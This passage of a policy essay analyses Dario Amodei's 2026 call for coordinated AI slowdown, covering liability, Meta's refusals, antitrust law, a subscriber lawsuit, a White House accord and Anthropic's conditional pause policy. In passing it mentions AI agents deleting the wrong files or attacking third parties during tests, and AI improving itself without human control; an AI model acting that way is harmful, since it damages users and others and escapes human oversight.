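David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, had already made the same case more forcefully. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post of 13 September, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He wrote that their companies were the frontier and that, by their own account, their lead was widening. If their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, they could do so without a cartel, a waiver or a new regulator. Slowing down would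 also protect them from lawsuits and give customers the reliable products they wanted. He added that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail.

This is a good argument. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable model for about two weeks that summer without waiting for anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms shows how a leader can profit from slowing down first. But the argument holds only while the leaders are well ahead of everyone else, or while the company that slows down would otherwise bear most of the harm it caused.

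Liability does not meet the second condition when the harm is very large. Suppose that releasing a model early has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, for an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If early release would earn it $20 billion, it will go ahead, and if the damage occurs, a court can do little about the other $9 trillion. Amodei answered in November that companies should stay fully liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that the country also needs regulation.

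Customers don't supply the missing incentive either. They notice when an agent deletes the wrong files and will pay for one that doesn't, but they are less likely to notice an attack on a third party during a test, or to pay to prevent one. The Muse delay is evidence that a company will unilaterally delay a product. However, that delay concerned the security of one release, whereas Amodei wanted to slow the improvement of the models themselves.

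Meta's position in the race may also explain its refusal. Its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). In August, Amodei had said that Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the leaders and helped smaller competitors, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In a post that The Code reproduces, he said he wanted pacing to affect only the very best models, not those catching up.

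If the leaders did that, Meta would gain ground even without agreeing to anything, just as the fifth state in the earlier example benefits from a treaty among the other four. It would have to slow down only once it had caught up, and by refusing now it can put off that decision until then. Refusing also avoids giving its competitors a say in what counts as safe. That matters if, as Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the company proposing the rules is also winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

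### Meta and the European code

Meta had refused a voluntary text before. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, covering transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, while Musk's company signed only the safety chapter. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Meta would not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act.

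The Act's duties applied to Meta from 2 August 2025 even though it refused to sign the code. Refusing let Meta keep the right to argue about what the law required. Companies that sign get a recognised way to show that they comply. Those that refuse have to find their own way and can expect more questions from the Commission, which can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

No statute backed Amodei's proposal, so Meta had no obligation to slow down before or after turning it down. But the company accepted existing law as the limit of what others could ask of it, both in 2025, when it objected that a text demanded more than the law did, and in 2026, when it said that liability law was already enough.

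### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Competing companies that agree to slow AI development might be breaking the law, though two governments could make the same agreement without anyone's permission. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would have to settle three questions about a slowdown agreement.

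1. *Did the companies agree?* A company that slows down by itself does not break Section 1, and neither do several that each decide to for their own reasons. But an agreement need not be written down. In a 1939 case about cinema tickets, the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors who had all received the same proposal, knew that their rivals had too, and acted on it.
2. *Which test applies?* Some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that the court does not ask about their effects or excuses. Price fixing is one, and a bare agreement to limit output is another. If the restriction forms part of a legitimate joint project, the court uses the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.
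3. *Does safety count as a benefit?* In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good and a defendant can't win by arguing that it is harmful. AI companies that called their race dangerous would be saying something very similar.

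Holland & Knight think that companies that promise to slow down together face much more legal risk than companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable. Joint funding is useful, but it doesn't commit the companies to slowing down.

Antitrust law is therefore hardest on conditional pledges, which are less risky for a developer than a promise to stop alone. An exchange of such pledges is also much easier to call an agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had earlier proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses and the others pause related work. The paper considers four versions, in which the developers act under public pressure, agree among themselves, share an auditor, or obey a law. Antitrust law mainly threatens the agreement and the shared auditor.

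On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the four companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, through the essay and the public replies to it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption.

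The essay itself weakens the complaint, because Amodei asked in it for legal permission to discuss limits, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on any. The replies mentioned no speed, date or quantity, and Altman's one firm promise, to admit evaluators, doesn't reduce what OpenAI can produce. The plaintiffs could cite the 1939 case, in which accepting an open invitation was enough to establish an agreement, but they would also have to show that the companies acted on the invitation.

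Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation. Plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, and defendants may have to hand over years of internal messages long before any verdict. Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny might deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

Neither Meta nor Microsoft is a defendant in the antitrust suit. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Zuckerberg's reasons for staying out closely match the plaintiffs' argument. Zuckerberg stated these reasons three days before the suit, so he was not responding to it, although Meta's lawyers could easily have foreseen the risk.

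### Whether anyone needs an exemption

Amodei had written that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable" talks among the companies. He thought officials should issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety but did not have to attend. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

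They were talking about different things. Altman wanted companies to publish their approaches to monitoring and misalignment, learn from one another and move towards shared standards. Existing law allows much of this, but a joint limit on the speed of development carries more antitrust risk. Sacks missed the same distinction when he told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. He advised them to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and he described them as having a duopoly. If the only two companies at the frontier made that agreement, they would be doing roughly what the plaintiffs accuse them of.

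Antitrust officials have mostly taken Altman's side. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, as saying that companies need no exemption because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would use it to keep competitors out.

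Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies they could share technical information about cyber threats. On the same basis, Anthropic and OpenAI could probably warn each other about a dangerous behaviour in their agents. The statement does not settle whether they could discuss how fast to develop models or when to release them.

Informal help from the government would not protect them either. In 1940, oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave no immunity unless it came through a procedure set by Congress. The Justice Department can also review a plan and say in advance that it does not intend to challenge it, but consumers can still sue. If officials had only mediated, as Amodei suggested they might, the companies would have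 been exposed, so they need a statute to be safe.

Such a statute looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the most powerful companies in history from antitrust law. Some smaller technology companies feared that the waiver would strengthen the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

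Relief is more likely to come from new guidelines. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering an update. New guidelines could make joint testing and sharing incident reports much less risky, but they can't legalise a limit on output.

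### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

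Zuckerberg had turned down Amodei two weeks before. Set beside the European code, his two decisions are easier to understand:

| Text | Does it limit the pace of development? | What stood behind it | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code, July 2025 | Not directly | The AI Act, with fines | Refused |
| Amodei's coordination among companies, September 2026 | Yes | No law, and some of it might be illegal | Refused |
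| White House accord, September 2026 | Not in the terms reported | The president's approval | Signed |

Meta could sign the accord without changing much. Zuckerberg had already said that Meta used independent evaluators, who are similar to external auditors. Each company would run its own controls, so Meta would not have to discuss its plans with competitors. The accord also added no legal duties, whereas signing the European code would have made it harder for Meta to argue with the Commission about what the Act requires.

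Refusing the accord would also have been riskier than refusing Amodei. A company that declined in public, while its main competitors stood next to the president, would still have to deal with an administration that enforces antitrust law, buys technology and negotiates with foreign regulators. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much this mattered, because the accord required so little that Meta could have signed it without any pressure. For the same reason, the signature is weak evidence of whether Meta would accept a firmer commitment.

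The government acted as a convener of the accord rather than a mediator, because it gathered the parties around the things they did not dispute. Amodei and Zuckerberg disagreed in mid-September and signed the same document at the end of the month, but the reported terms don't address whether the companies should limit their speed together, which is what they had disagreed about. The government was also a poor candidate for a mediator. A mediator can favour one side and still be useful, but the government openly opposed the main proposal. Trump had said in mid-September that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

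The accord got all six companies to accept some form of outside scrutiny, which Amodei's essay had not done. Amodei later said that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. He may have overstated the similarity, because an auditor who visits and examines records can find out much less than someone who works in the building every day.

### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic made its own restraint depend on its rivals seven months before Amodei asked them for help. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but it dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would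 no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that the old promise was the riskiest kind of unilateral restraint, because a less careful rival could take the lead and the danger would remain.

But if every company adopts the new rule, they may all keep their word without anyone pausing. For example, three companies might each be willing to pause for safety only when at least six months ahead. If the leader is two months ahead of the second company and four ahead of the third, its lead is too short and the other two have no lead at all, so nobody pauses. The closer the race, the less likely it is that anyone will stop, although a close race is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a small lead loses little by slowing down to see whether its rival follows, which suggests a different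 rule.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

The three companies in the example would all pause if each could trust the others to pause too. They would have to exchange promises first, and the Sherman Act may prevent that. A company can therefore sincerely offer to restrain itself if its rivals do, yet never restrain itself. It also has less standing to complain when a rival stays out. Zuckerberg told the others to act alone if they thought it right, which is roughly what Anthropic had promised to do until February.

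Not all of Anthropic's commitments are conditional. It promised to admit evaluators whatever its competitors did, and in November Amodei announced further voluntary steps and repeated that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its critics have noticed the tension. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list that includes both the February change and the company's remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this will find it very hard to slow down while a competitor is close behind.

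### How companies differ from governments

A government can regulate a company that refuses an agreement, but no institution can do the same to the United States or China. Amodei relied on this power over companies in September when he wrote that regulating all American frontier companies would be the most effective method, because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. A law would also remove the antitrust problem, since companies that slow down to comply with a statute have not conspired.

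Companies can also open themselves to inspection more easily than states can. In a single essay, Anthropic promised to give outsiders desks and access badges, which is far more than Washington or Beijing has offered the other. The obstacle for a company is mostly its trade secrets, which a contract can partly protect. But a company can change its policy at any time, as Anthropic did in February, whereas a state usually has to give notice before leaving a treaty. Holland & Knight add that directors who agree to slow down must consider their legal duties to shareholders. Those duties will matter more to Anthropic once it sells shares to the public.

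By November Amodei had moved most of his effort to legislation. His second essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and pacing. He still opposes a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic had been more cautious in a draft federal bill, which it shared with congressional offices and which leaked that autumn. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the company's head of federal affairs, who said the draft left out some ideas partly because the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy.

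If Congress passed such a law, Zuckerberg's consent would no longer matter. But to pass it, supporters would have to persuade Trump and a Republican majority that had largely taken his view of regulation. They would also have to define pacing precisely enough for a court to enforce it, which Amodei and the executives who praised his essay have not yet done.
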